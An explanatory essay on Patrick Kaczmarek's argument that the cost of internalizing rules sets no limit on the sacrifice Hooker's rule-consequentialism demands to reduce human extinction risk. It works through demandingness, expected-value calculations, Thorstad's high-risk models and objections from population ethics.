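# Patrick Kaczmarek on Rule-Consequentialism and the Long-Term Future of Humanity

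## Hooker's rule-consequentialism and its limit on sacrifice

Rule-consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. In *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016), Patrick Kaczmarek asks how much sacrifice the theory would require to lower the risk of human extinction. He developed the paper while Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was hosting him. He has a PhD in moral philosophy from Glasgow, according to CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre.

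Kaczmarek criticizes the version of rule-consequentialism in Brad Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Hooker thinks people can be morally required to sacrifice a good deal, but only up to a point. Kaczmarek argues that this limit fails for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The dispute depends on how Hooker derives the limit, which starts with the choice between judging acts and judging rules.

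### Judging acts and judging rules

Act-consequentialism judges each act separately, and counts it as wrong if and only if some available alternative would have produced more good. Hooker explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003, revised 2023) that hardly any act-consequentialist thinks people should make everyday decisions by calculating consequences. People often lack the information, or getting it would take more effort than the decision justifies. They also miscalculate, usually in their own favour, and it would be hard to trust a neighbour who broke promises whenever doing so seemed to produce more good. So act-consequentialists mostly recommend living by familiar rules against violence, theft and lying. They use these rules to decide what to do, but do not think the rules make an act right or wrong.

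Rule-consequentialism also uses rules to determine which acts are right. Hooker (2020) gives an example in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you truthfully say that you did. The boss is annoyed, your relationship suffers, and no good comes of it. An act-consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results has to call your honest answer wrong, even though you followed the rule that act-consequentialists recommend. A rule-consequentialist can call it right, because a code that forbids lying does more good than one that lets people lie to avoid conflict at work.

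The two theories also differ in how much sacrifice they require. Under act-consequentialism, a person of average means must keep giving to others until a further gift would hurt her more than it helped them. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theory. This is known as the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much sacrifice, and Hooker wants a theory that avoids it.

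### The formula

Driver (2002), in her review *Ideal Code, Real World*, quotes Hooker's formula in full. Under this formula, an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the set of rules that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalized it. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and the calculation includes the burdens of getting people to internalize the code. If two codes tie for the highest expected value, the one closer to conventional morality is the ideal code.

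A person has internalized a rule only if it shapes what they want and are disposed to do, so a rule can have effects before anybody acts on it. Hooker imagines a code that forbids parents to take a special interest in their own children. The prohibition alone would distress many parents, and some could obey it only by suppressing their affection.

Hooker assumes that an overwhelming majority accepts the code, rather than everyone, because he wants a code for a world that has thieves and psychopaths. If everyone accepted the right rules and kept them, nobody would need rules about punishment, and since every rule takes some effort to teach, the ideal code would leave those rules out. He suggests acceptance by around 90 per cent of people, and concedes that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

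The learners are new generations because Hooker does not want old prejudices to affect the result. Suppose a society has brought its members up to believe that women should serve men. If the calculation included the burden of converting those adults, the sexist code would gain an advantage merely because people already held it. Hooker therefore imagines teaching each code to children who have no moral code yet, though they do have natural leanings, chiefly towards themselves and a few others. In a later version of the formula, quoted in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard 2022), he also leaves out any generation that comes after some new development has made complex or demanding codes much easier to internalize, so the test takes human nature roughly as it is.

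The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The probabilities are the ones the evidence supports, regardless of what people believe.

The priority for the worst off changes how the values add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares two ways of distributing well-being between a group of 10,000 people and a group of 100,000. In the first, each person in the small group has 1 unit and each person in the large group has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. In the second, they have 8 and 9, for a total of 980,000. A plain sum favours the first distribution. If the well-being of the worse-off group counts five times as much, the totals become 1,050,000 and 1,300,000, which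 favours the second. The factor of five is only an illustration, and according to the entry it is hard to pick any such number without being arbitrary. Driver notes that Hooker adopts the priority hesitantly, since it departs from strict impartiality.

### What a demanding code costs

Internalization cost is what it takes to get each new generation to learn a rule and be moved by it. It is the part of the formula that produces the limit on sacrifice, and the encyclopedia entry shows how with two imaginary codes. Code A is simple and relatively undemanding, and once people have accepted it, its expected value is *n*. Code B is more complicated and asks more of people. Once accepted, it is worth *n* + 5. On that comparison B wins. But A costs 1 to internalize and B costs 7:

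- Code A: *n* − 1
- Code B: *n* + 5 − 7 = *n* − 2

Code A wins by one unit, even though a society that already accepted Code B would be better off.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on their relative size. If B's acceptance had been worth *n* + 7, B would have won by one unit. The theory does not rule out a very demanding code in advance. Hooker's limit is a prediction that, as a code requires more sacrifice, the burden of instilling it will at some point outweigh the extra good it does. Kaczmarek challenges that prediction by claiming that the limit fails for existential risk.

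Hooker bases this prediction on a view of how children learn rules. Rules that are too numerous or complicated are hard to learn, but a rule that demands great sacrifice for strangers may be easy to understand. Hooker writes that the difficulty is motivational. People naturally care far more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, so the training has to overcome this partiality, and it gets harder as the likely demands increase. He also reports an old utilitarian worry, which he traces to Henry Sidgwick, that human beings may be able to care passionately about a few people or weakly about everyone, but not strongly about everyone. If that is right, making people fully impartial would leave them with only weak concerns. Hooker thinks the drawbacks would be prohibitive even if Sidgwick's psychology is mistaken. This is plausible if people must care as much about every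 stranger as about themselves. It is much less clear how far short of full impartiality the drawbacks begin to outweigh the benefits, and Hooker offers no measurement that would settle it.

### Disasters and famine

Critics used to accuse rule-consequentialists of "rule-worship" because of cases where keeping a rule seems foolish, such as when obeying a rule against lying means telling a murderer where his victim is hiding. Hooker answers that the ideal code would contain a prevent disaster rule, which tells people to prevent disasters even if they must make some sacrifice or break another rule. It applies only when a great deal is at stake. Without that restriction, people could lie or steal for any small gain in overall good, and the theory would have the same practical implications as act-consequentialism. How much must be at stake depends on the rule being broken. A fairly modest disaster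 can justify breaking a promise, but only a far worse one can justify seriously injuring somebody.

This rule could demand a great deal in response to famine. The starvation of innocent people is surely a disaster, and someone with money to spare can often save a few of them through a good charity, and then a few more. In a passage of the 2000 book that Woollard quotes, Hooker says that an unlimited requirement would have you giving "at least to the point where you yourself are impoverished". The demandingness objection would then apply to rule-consequentialism too.

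No single gift has to be large for this to happen. In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle (2009) credits the general point to James Fishkin. A principle strong enough to make you save one life at a minor sacrifice becomes overwhelming when there are millions of lives to save, each at a minor sacrifice. But a principle weak enough to avoid this lets you leave someone to die rather than make a trivial sacrifice.

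The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed limiting the sacrifice required of people by letting them give extra weight to their own interests in each decision. Noggle tests this with a rough example in which learning the guitar is his lifelong dream and matters to him a quarter as much as his eyesight. The lessons cost $5,000. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that blinds people, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money could save the sight of 2,500 people. He would have to count his own interests ten thousand times as heavily as theirs to be allowed the lessons. With that weighting, he could also refuse to spend a dollar on a bottle of water to put out a fire that was about to ruin a stranger's $10,000 car.

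Hooker's solution is to count a person's sacrifices together over her whole life. People should help those in greater need even when the sacrifices add up to a significant cost, but that cost is to be counted, in his words, "aggregately not iteratively". If someone gives $50 at a time, counting iteratively means weighing each $50 against a life separately, so she should always give. When the gifts are counted aggregately, each one is added to all the earlier ones, and she may stop once the total is large enough.

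The limit on required sacrifice is vague, which Hooker accepts for the sake of flexibility. Driver quotes his assurance that the requirement is not so high that people must give up all their personal projects or deep relationships. Hooker later wrote that the rules on helping others and preventing disaster can require significant sacrifice but no more, although people may do more if they choose. He says "can require" because some people may be so badly off all their lives that nothing they could give up would help anyone else as much as losing it would harm them.

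Driver questions how well the limit fits with the prevent disaster rule. Suppose Molly could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving her entire fortune to Oxfam. This seems like a disaster she could prevent, yet Hooker's limit apparently lets her keep her money. Common sense may agree, but as Driver says, people also tend to think that personal projects must sometimes give way to a greater good. By contrast, Tom Carson argued in 1991 that rule-consequentialism is extremely demanding in the real world, despite Hooker's claims. Tim Mulgan, who has since developed a version of the theory, agreed in 2001.

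Hooker does allow one exception, on page 169 of the book. He supports requiring extreme self-sacrifice in truly exceptional cases, where nothing else would secure a good on the order of "the saving of a significant proportion of humanity". This fits reasonably well with his reasoning about how hard rules are to teach. If rules are harder to teach when they are likely to demand more, a demand that almost nobody will face should add little difficulty. Hooker also seems to have in mind a person whose own sacrifice makes the difference between rescue and catastrophe. The exception's implications are less obvious for somebody whose donation would very slightly lower the probability of a catastrophe, in a world where millions of others could donate too.

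### Alice at the pond

Noggle imagines that Alice has already sacrificed as much as such a limit requires, wherever it is set. She then walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Pulling the child out would at worst muddy her clothes, but because she has reached her limit, the rescue is optional. Under the theory, she may walk on and we could still praise her for her beneficence.

The philosopher Garrett Cullity, who defends a similar limit, replies that Alice could save the child and deduct the price of the clothes from her next donation. This works only for people who are still contributing, and Alice has finished. She might have given away a large inheritance or spent twenty years working for Médecins Sans Frontières.

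The case is especially awkward for Hooker because he defends rule-consequentialism largely on the ground that it fits the moral convictions people hold after careful reflection. He raises the difficulty himself, asking, in a phrase borrowed from Thomas Gray's "Elegy", how it could ever be permissible to "shut the gates of mercy on mankind". His answer, which he repeated twenty years later, is that he can see no other way to keep morality from demanding too much.

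Noggle proposes an alternative, in which beneficence means adopting other people's welfare as one of the central aims of one's life. Such an aim leaves room for discretion. Somebody restoring an old house does not work on it at every opportunity, and a moderately affluent person might meet the requirement with something like a traditional tithe. But a central aim is never finished. If a man says he is set on climbing six mountains but will not wade into a shallow pond for a lost necklace whose reward would pay for his next expedition, we stop believing him. Alice's commitment to other people would be just as hard to believe in if she left the child. Hooker objects that views of this type do not settle how much help people must give. Noggle's version does leave that vague, but he regards the vagueness as an advantage.

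Woollard keeps closer to Hooker's own theory. She thinks the trouble comes from treating all cases of saving a life alike, and she uses an example from Peter Unger to show that they differ. Bob is seventy and about to retire. Apart from a $3,000 emergency fund, he has put all his money into a Bugatti that he cannot insure. A runaway trolley is heading for a child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the trolley onto the track where the car is parked. Most people think he must do so, even though he would have barely enough to live on for his remaining fifteen or twenty years. Most people also think that nobody has to give their life savings to famine relief, and a single threshold for sacrifice cannot account for both judgments.

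So on Woollard's account, what counts as a disaster when deciding what someone must give up should depend on the kind of sacrifice, the relationship between the agent and the victim, and how the sacrifice is connected with the rescue. People have a duty to contribute regularly towards meeting ongoing need, and a separate duty to make substantial sacrifices when they are personally involved in a crisis. Being close by, having met the victim, and being the only possible rescuer all help to make someone personally involved. Alice has to save the child however much she has already given to charity, but that does not mean she has to give more to charity.

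This could look like special pleading. Hooker's theory needs rules that people can absorb, and Woollard herself argues that a code would be hard to teach if it drew arbitrary lines, such as treating pain on Tuesdays differently from pain on other days. She answers that people feel a victim's need more strongly when he is right in front of them, so a rule about personal involvement fits human inclinations and should be fairly easy to internalize. Such crises are also rare, which limits the total demand. She allows that someone who kept meeting them might eventually say he had done enough. This restores a version of the limit, though a person would have to be very unlucky to reach it.

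Woollard's reply deals well with Alice but helps less with extinction, where most of the people who stand to lose are not yet born and hardly anyone is the only possible rescuer. By those criteria, contributing to humanity's survival looks more like famine relief than like the pond. Woollard touches on the far future when she discusses what "disaster" means. If it proved very hard to get people to care about future people, a code that gave them much weight would have very high internalization costs, and rule-consequentialists might want to add an "escape clause" for disasters that the ideal code itself overlooks. Such a clause could not take its meaning of "disaster" from the code, as Hooker's prevent disaster rule does on her reading. She calls this a very interesting question but does not try to answer it.

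## Why the limit fails for existential risk

Hooker's limit on sacrifice depends on the cost of teaching a demanding rule. Kaczmarek argues in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* that this cost sets no limit when the disaster is human extinction. His argument has four steps:

1. The cost of teaching a rule limits its demands only if that cost outweighs the extra good a more demanding rule would do.
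2. Extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny reduction in its probability does an astronomical amount of good.
3. No cost of teaching people to make the necessary sacrifices could outweigh that much good.
4. So the cost of teaching does not limit what the ideal code can demand for the sake of humanity's survival.

The abstract states the conclusion, and a note in the article gives the calculation behind step 2. Steps 1 and 3 are a reconstruction of the reasoning that connects the calculation to the conclusion.

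Hooker's exception for saving a large part of humanity takes little effort to teach only because such emergencies are rare. Existential risk, however, is always present. Someone with money to spare can donate every year to make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic slightly less likely. A rule requiring such contributions would apply to most affluent people throughout their lives, so by Hooker's own reasoning it would take a lot of effort to teach. Kaczmarek therefore has to show that the rule is worth that effort.

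Working out which projects do most for humanity's survival is immensely complicated, and Kaczmarek agrees that people could not absorb a rule that told them to do it. He thinks institutions should make these calculations, so that individuals need only learn a general rule to minimize existential risk. This makes the rule easier to understand, but Hooker's main worry is about motivation. A referee asked Kaczmarek why people do not think of an existential threat as they would of an attack by a malicious enemy. The answer would bear directly on how hard the rule is to teach, but he left the question for later.

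### A hundred billion expected lives

Kaczmarek cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

Kaczmarek supposes that at least 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, could live in the future. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, traces this figure to a rough calculation by Nick Bostrom. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time, the future contains 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a hundred years each.

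Kaczmarek then supposes that we raise the probability of survival by 0.00001, a thousandth of one per cent. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ gives an expected 10¹¹, or 100 billion, additional lives.

Samuel Scheffler's proposal that people may give extra weight to their own interests also fails when the numbers are this large. Mogensen explains that, on Bostrom's figures, lowering the risk of extinction by just over a millionth of one percentage point is worth more than saving 100 million people. You would have to give your own life more than 100 million times the weight of a stranger's to be excused from dying for that reduction.

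### One generation or every generation

Whether step 3 holds depends on who would lose welfare under the rule. A simple test, which is neither Kaczmarek's nor Hooker's, is to compare the 100 billion expected lives with that loss.

Suppose first that only one generation bears the burden, and that it has 8 billion members. Even if the rule destroyed everything of value in their lives, the loss would equal 8 billion good lives. The expected gain is more than twelve times as large. Hooker gives some priority to the worst off, but the gain would still be larger even if each of those 8 billion lives counted five times. So Kaczmarek is right by a wide margin on this version of the test.

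But Hooker's formula evaluates a code by what happens when "each new generation" internalizes it. Children will have to learn the rule a thousand years from now, and a million years from now, so its costs recur for as long as humanity lasts. Let *V* be the value of the whole future if humanity survives, and *s* the probability of survival without the rule. The rule raises that probability by *d*, and costs every person a fraction *c* of the value of their life, including both the training and the sacrifices. Leaving aside the lives people would live before an extinction, the expected values are:

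- Without the rule: *sV*
- With the rule: (*s* + *d*)(1 − *c*)*V*

The rule does better only if *c* is less than *d*/(*s* + *d*). This condition doesn't depend on *V*, so it makes no difference whether the future holds 10¹⁶ lives or a trillion times as many. A larger future contains more people who benefit from the rule, but also more who bear its burdens.

Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving without the rule. If the rule adds Kaczmarek's 0.00001 to that chance, it is worth having only if it reduces the value of each person's life by less than 0.00125 per cent, which is like losing about eleven hours from a hundred-year life. If the rule instead adds 0.1, raising the chance of survival to 90 per cent, it can reduce the value of each person's life by up to about 11 per cent, or eleven years out of a hundred, and still be worth having.

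So step 3 does not follow from the size of the future alone. Kaczmarek also needs the rule to reduce the risk substantially, or its burdens to fall mainly on a limited number of generations. Both are possible. Once little risk remained, a rule to minimize existential risk would require little of people and be easy to teach. If the demanding period lasted 125 generations of 8 billion people, and each person lost a tenth of the value of their life, the total loss would equal the gain of 100 billion lives. Kaczmarek also uses 0.00001 only to illustrate how small a useful reduction could be. If nearly everyone in every generation worked to prevent extinction, they might reduce the risk by far more.

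Even then, some limit would probably remain, because the first sacrifices are likely to do more good than later ones. In an invented example, a moderate code lowers the value of each person's life by 5 per cent and raises the chance of survival from 80 to 88 per cent. Its expected value is 0.88 × 0.95, or 83.6 per cent of *V*. A stricter code lowers the value of each life by 15 per cent and raises the chance of survival to 93 per cent. Its expected value is 0.93 × 0.85, or about 79 per cent of *V*, which is worse than the moderate code and slightly worse than having no such rule. A limit can therefore apply even when a great deal is at stake, though it could be much higher than the one Hooker has in mind.

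Widespread compliance can also increase what a theory demands. Mogensen discusses an economic model in which savings earn 4 per cent and there is a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in each period. Under standard assumptions, maximizing welfare across generations requires people to save about 97 per cent of what they produce. This result depends on every later generation saving at the required rate too. If one of them were going to consume everything it inherited, the present generation would have much less reason to save. Rule-consequentialism evaluates codes on the assumption that almost everybody accepts them, so a rule-consequentialist cannot avoid such a demand by predicting that later generations will disobey.

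### If the risk stays high

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives is based on the assumption that humanity will last a billion years once it gets past the present danger. David Thorstad questions this kind of assumption in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who want to prioritize existential risk also think the risk is very high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that if the risk is high and stays high, reducing it now is worth much less than people suppose, since something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

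His simplest model treats every century that humanity survives as equally valuable and assumes a constant risk *r* of extinction per century. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, or only four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent. Suppose we cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, without affecting later risks. This raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.02. Surviving it is worth five centuries, the present one and an expected four more, so the reduction is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century.

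In this model, Kaczmarek's 0.00001 would be worth 0.00005 of a century. With a billion people alive at a time, each living about a hundred years, that is 50,000 lives instead of 100 billion, which would not come close to justifying heavy sacrifices by 8 billion people.

The reduction is worth more if the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers a future in which the risk stays at 20 per cent for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries in this case, because humanity can expect to survive almost a thousand more centuries if it reaches the safe period. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value falls back to a tenth of a century, since humanity is very unlikely to reach safety whatever we do now.

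Thorstad doubts that safety will come quickly enough. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they don't explain in enough detail how this would lower the risk by so much. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more developed argument, based on an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists worry about new technology. He also objects that real societies may spend less on safety than they should.

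Thorstad thinks his argument may let consequentialists put present people first without giving up their theory. It helps Hooker less than it seems to, because his code applies to every generation. If people cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the future is worth about 4.6 centuries instead of four in Thorstad's simple model. By the same break-even test as before, a rule that achieved this could reduce the value of each person's life by up to about 12 per cent. If the rule cut the risk by nine tenths in every century, the future would be worth 49 centuries and the reduction could be up to about 92 per cent. A short future reduces the rule's total burden as well as its total benefit, so Thorstad's argument cannot restore Hooker's limit if each generation can greatly reduce the risk it faces.

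*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, concedes that small risks add up. Even if the chance of extinction were only 0.001 per cent in each thousand years, humanity would have only about a 0.0045 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. But the reply argues that advanced technology might create an enormous amount of welfare in a short time, so the stakes could be huge even if humanity eventually dies out.

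Another answer is that nobody should be certain the risk will stay high. Rendall, who teaches international relations and political theory at Nottingham, thinks it reasonable to give a 5 or 10 per cent probability to something securing humanity's long-term survival, though he calls this just his subjective judgement. If 5 per cent is right, Kaczmarek's 100 billion expected lives fall to roughly 5 billion. That could still justify one generation of 8 billion people giving up more than half the value of their lives. Thorstad's models are a good reason to distrust the 10¹⁶ figure, but someone would need to be very confident that long-term safety is unachievable to conclude that the stakes are small.

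### Do possible lives count?

All these calculations count the good lives of people who may never exist. Some philosophers reject that because they accept the Procreative Asymmetry, the view that we have a moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be happy. Kaczmarek does not find this view attractive, but he acknowledges that his argument will not persuade readers who hold it.

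Rendall gives an example that makes it hard to accept that additional good lives have no value. In one scenario, a virus kills seven billion people at once and then ten million a year for 10,000 years, 107 billion deaths in total. In the other, eight billion people die at once and humanity goes extinct. If additional good lives have no value, the first scenario looks far worse. Most people would surely disagree, and Rendall concludes from this that such lives do have value. He concedes that the example does not refute people who think it is better not to create anyone, or those who count only people who will exist whatever we do.

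The future can still matter enormously under the Asymmetry. Mogensen points out that infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which may make a child's life worse than nothing, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, 10¹⁶ people would include about 31 billion such children. The prospect of such lives gives us a reason to prevent terrible suffering if humanity survives, but no reason to make survival more likely. On a strict reading of the Asymmetry, it even counts in favour of extinction.

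Kaczmarek offers these readers a version of his argument that replaces extinction with what Tim Mulgan calls a broken world, where resources cannot meet everyone's basic needs and each generation is worse off than the last. People exist in that future, so the argument does not depend on counting the happiness of those who are never born. This version still supports a demanding duty to protect the future, but the duty is to prevent a broken world rather than extinction. Some projects would reduce both risks, while others, such as deflecting a giant asteroid, might mainly prevent extinction. Different people would also probably be born in the broken world than in a better one, so its inhabitants could not complain that we had made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This version therefore works only for readers who think one future can be worse than another even when no particular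 person is worse off in it.

In later work, Kaczmarek and Simon Beard have looked for other objections to extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, respond to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who both deny that preventing many good lives would make extinction wrong. Kaczmarek and Beard also argue, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, that causing extinction would wrong our forebears who made sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. They compare this to a case in which Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and loses ten years of his own life. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift.

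Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thinks the argument assumes, without support, that creating people with good lives benefits them. She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children. They renovate their kitchen instead, and she denies that they have betrayed her trust, since they never agreed to anything. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray her trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen could be too much to ask. They add that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so there is no need to say exactly when its benefits are fully realized.

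This reply is sensible, but it also shows why the argument cannot support the demands in Kaczmarek's earlier article. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that people cannot oblige others to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves, so a duty to our forebears has its own limit. Such a duty is also hard to fit into Hooker's theory, in which the ideal code is determined by its effects on well-being. Wronging the dead would count against a code only if it reduced somebody's well-being.

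### Caring about distant people

Kaczmarek has since moved towards giving distant people less weight. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that we should be less concerned about well-being the further in the future it lies. One reason is that only people alive now can help each other now, while future people can also receive help from their own contemporaries. They also do not think efficiency alone can oblige us to carry more than our fair share of the burden, even though we may be able to help future people more efficiently than they can help themselves.

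They nevertheless claim that this weakens the case for preventing extinction only slightly, since extinction would eliminate the future instead of making it marginally worse. This claim is hard to reconcile with the calculation in Kaczmarek's earlier article. If concern fell by 0.1 per cent a year, a billion years would count for about as much as one thousand years at today's level of concern. The expected gain of 100 billion lives would fall to about 100,000. Preventing extinction could still be more important than other ways of helping future people, but it would no longer justify almost unlimited sacrifice by present people.

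Woollard raises the possibility that people could not be taught to care about those who will live in the far future. Kaczmarek's reasoning seems to treat the difficulty of motivating people as a drawback that a large enough benefit can outweigh. But the benefit depends on people acting on the rule. If the training did not change what they did, it would not reduce the risk, and the size of the future would be irrelevant. Woollard's "escape clause" could either permit or require people to go beyond the ideal code. Only a requirement would demand sacrifice, but that demand would come from an addition to Hooker's theory.

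However, Kaczmarek may not need people to care about the far future. Someone can work to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic because it would kill their children, and that work also protects everyone who might live later. This motive should be much easier to instil than concern for the far future, although it may not be strong enough to support every sacrifice that would be justified if we counted 10¹⁶ lives.

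## Why Kaczmarek thinks the demand makes life better

If the cost of teaching a rule puts no limit on what people must give up for humanity's survival, rule-consequentialism seems open to the demandingness objection after all. Kaczmarek accepts that the theory can require a great deal here, but he does not think this counts against it. His reasoning in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* concerns what he calls persistent global harms, meaning lasting, widespread harms such as hunger:

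1. Persistent global harms leave humanity less able to handle existential threats, and ending them would leave it better prepared.
2. So ending them significantly improves humanity's chances of survival.
3. So a rule to minimize existential risk would direct people to end them.
4. Ending them also makes life better for humanity as a whole.
5. So the rule's demands are no trouble for rule-consequentialism.

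Step 3 is a reconstruction, while the other steps come from the abstract and a long note about hunger. Steps 1 and 2 could be true even if other projects reduced the risk far more, in which case step 3 would not follow. Step 5 follows from step 4 only if a rule that benefits humanity as a whole cannot be too demanding for the individuals who bear its burdens.

### Inspectors and food parcels

Kaczmarek distinguishes direct from indirect approaches to existential risk. A direct approach targets one threat and does little else. His example is sending UN inspectors to Iran to check that its nuclear facilities follow the rules. An indirect approach lowers the risk by solving another problem that is worth solving for its own sake. Giving food and clothing to Iran's poorest people would help them in any case, and Kaczmarek says it would arguably also make the region more stable.

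Kaczmarek draws on an example from Beckstead's (2013) dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in which Beckstead imagines curing a child's blindness. The proximate benefits are those that come soon and are fairly predictable, mainly a better life for the child. But the child may also become a more productive worker, and the parents will have more time for other things. These changes affect other people, who affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these spreading consequences ripple effects. If they compound for long enough, as economic growth has done for two centuries, they could far outweigh the benefit to the child.

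However, not all ripple effects make humanity safer. Some only speed up development, which brings the same future sooner. For example, if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later. Other ripple effects change the world's trajectory, Beckstead's term for the general course of its development, and preventing extinction would be an extreme case. Kaczmarek needs the end of hunger to make extinction less likely, not just to make the world richer sooner.

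Reducing hunger might well improve our chances. People who cannot get enough to eat have little chance to contribute to research on pandemics, and a government that cannot feed its people may be a dangerous neighbour. But the abstract calls the improvement significant, and the Iranian example makes it plausible only that our chances would improve, not that the improvement would be large. Beckstead wrote that nobody knew how much the ripple effects of ordinary actions influence the far future, or how positive that influence is.

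### Who does the calculating

The indirect approach especially needs Kaczmarek's division of labour, in which institutions set the priorities and individuals learn only a general rule. Anybody can see how weapons inspectors help to prevent a nuclear war, but few people would work out for themselves how a programme against malnutrition might do so. If an institution has already worked this out, people can contribute without having to do it themselves.

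This keeps the rule simple but does not settle how much people must contribute, and an institution that sincerely tried to minimize existential risk could ask for most of what they earn. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the value of the far future, because that reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on the far future's value.

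Kaczmarek could reply that voters would support the policy, because Hooker tests a rule by supposing that nearly everyone has internalized it. But then the rule must motivate voters to support heavy sacrifices, which brings back Hooker's worry about motivation.

### Greaves's worry about speed

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a different worry with Kaczmarek. Removing global harms might speed up development, which could give people a dangerous technology sooner.

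Kaczmarek replies with the distinction between state risks and step risks from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, and it adds up for as long as the situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect the asteroid. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the arrival of a new technology, and usually depends more on how people make the transition than on how long it takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

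Kaczmarek treats the dangers of new technology as step risks, so they depend on how well prepared humanity is when the technology arrives. He thinks ending hunger would leave us better prepared even if the technology came sooner.

The distinction alone cannot establish this. With a step risk there is no general presumption for or against delay, according to the EA Forum, so an earlier arrival could still be worse if it left less time to prepare. Suppose a technology carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction if nobody prepares for it, and each year of preparation removes 0.1 percentage points. If it arrives in 100 years, the risk is 10 per cent. If ending hunger brings the arrival forward to 80 years from now, and the better-fed world prepares 50 per cent more effectively each year, the risk falls to 8 per cent. If that world prepares only 10 per cent more effectively, the risk rises to 11.2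 per cent. Preparation has to become more than 25 per cent more effective for the earlier arrival to reduce the risk. Kaczmarek believes the gain in preparedness is large enough, but his note contains no estimate of the gain or of the acceleration.

Bostrom himself is warier of speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, he finds fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, largely because he judges the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. Toby Ord's estimate of natural risks supports him. Ord puts them at one in ten thousand per century, so arriving 20 years sooner avoids a risk of only about 0.002 per cent. Kaczmarek's reply works better for nuclear war, which looks like a state risk because the danger lasts as long as countries keep the weapons. If aid calms a region where war is possible, it reduces that danger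 every year.

At the end of the same note, Kaczmarek concedes that we are "problematically clueless" about how particular interventions will shape the far future. Philosophers call this the problem of cluelessness. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* describes a version in which we have no idea what most of the consequences of our actions will be.

This concession does more damage to the indirect approach than to the direct one. When an inspector finds a secret weapons plant, the effect on nuclear risk is fairly clear, whereas a long and uncertain chain of events connects a food parcel with humanity's survival. Kaczmarek could say that he is clueless only about particular interventions and still confident that a world without hunger would cope better with threats. That is reasonable, just as someone can be confident that exercise is healthy without knowing what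 one run will do. But institutions have to choose particular interventions, and if they cannot tell which ones reduce the risk, they may as well choose by near-term benefits. They would probably still feed the hungry, but for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### The people who pay

If ending hunger does make humanity much safer, Kaczmarek expects things to get better "for our population". But the demandingness objection concerns individuals, and Hooker's limit depends on how much one person has given up over her whole life.

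Suppose a billion affluent people have 10 units of well-being each and a billion hungry people have 2. A rule takes 3 units from each affluent person and gives 5 to each hungry one. Total well-being rises from 12 billion to 14 billion, and the change looks better still if the worst off have priority. But each affluent person loses 30 per cent of her well-being, which raises the demandingness objection again. Kaczmarek does not answer it in the abstract or notes.

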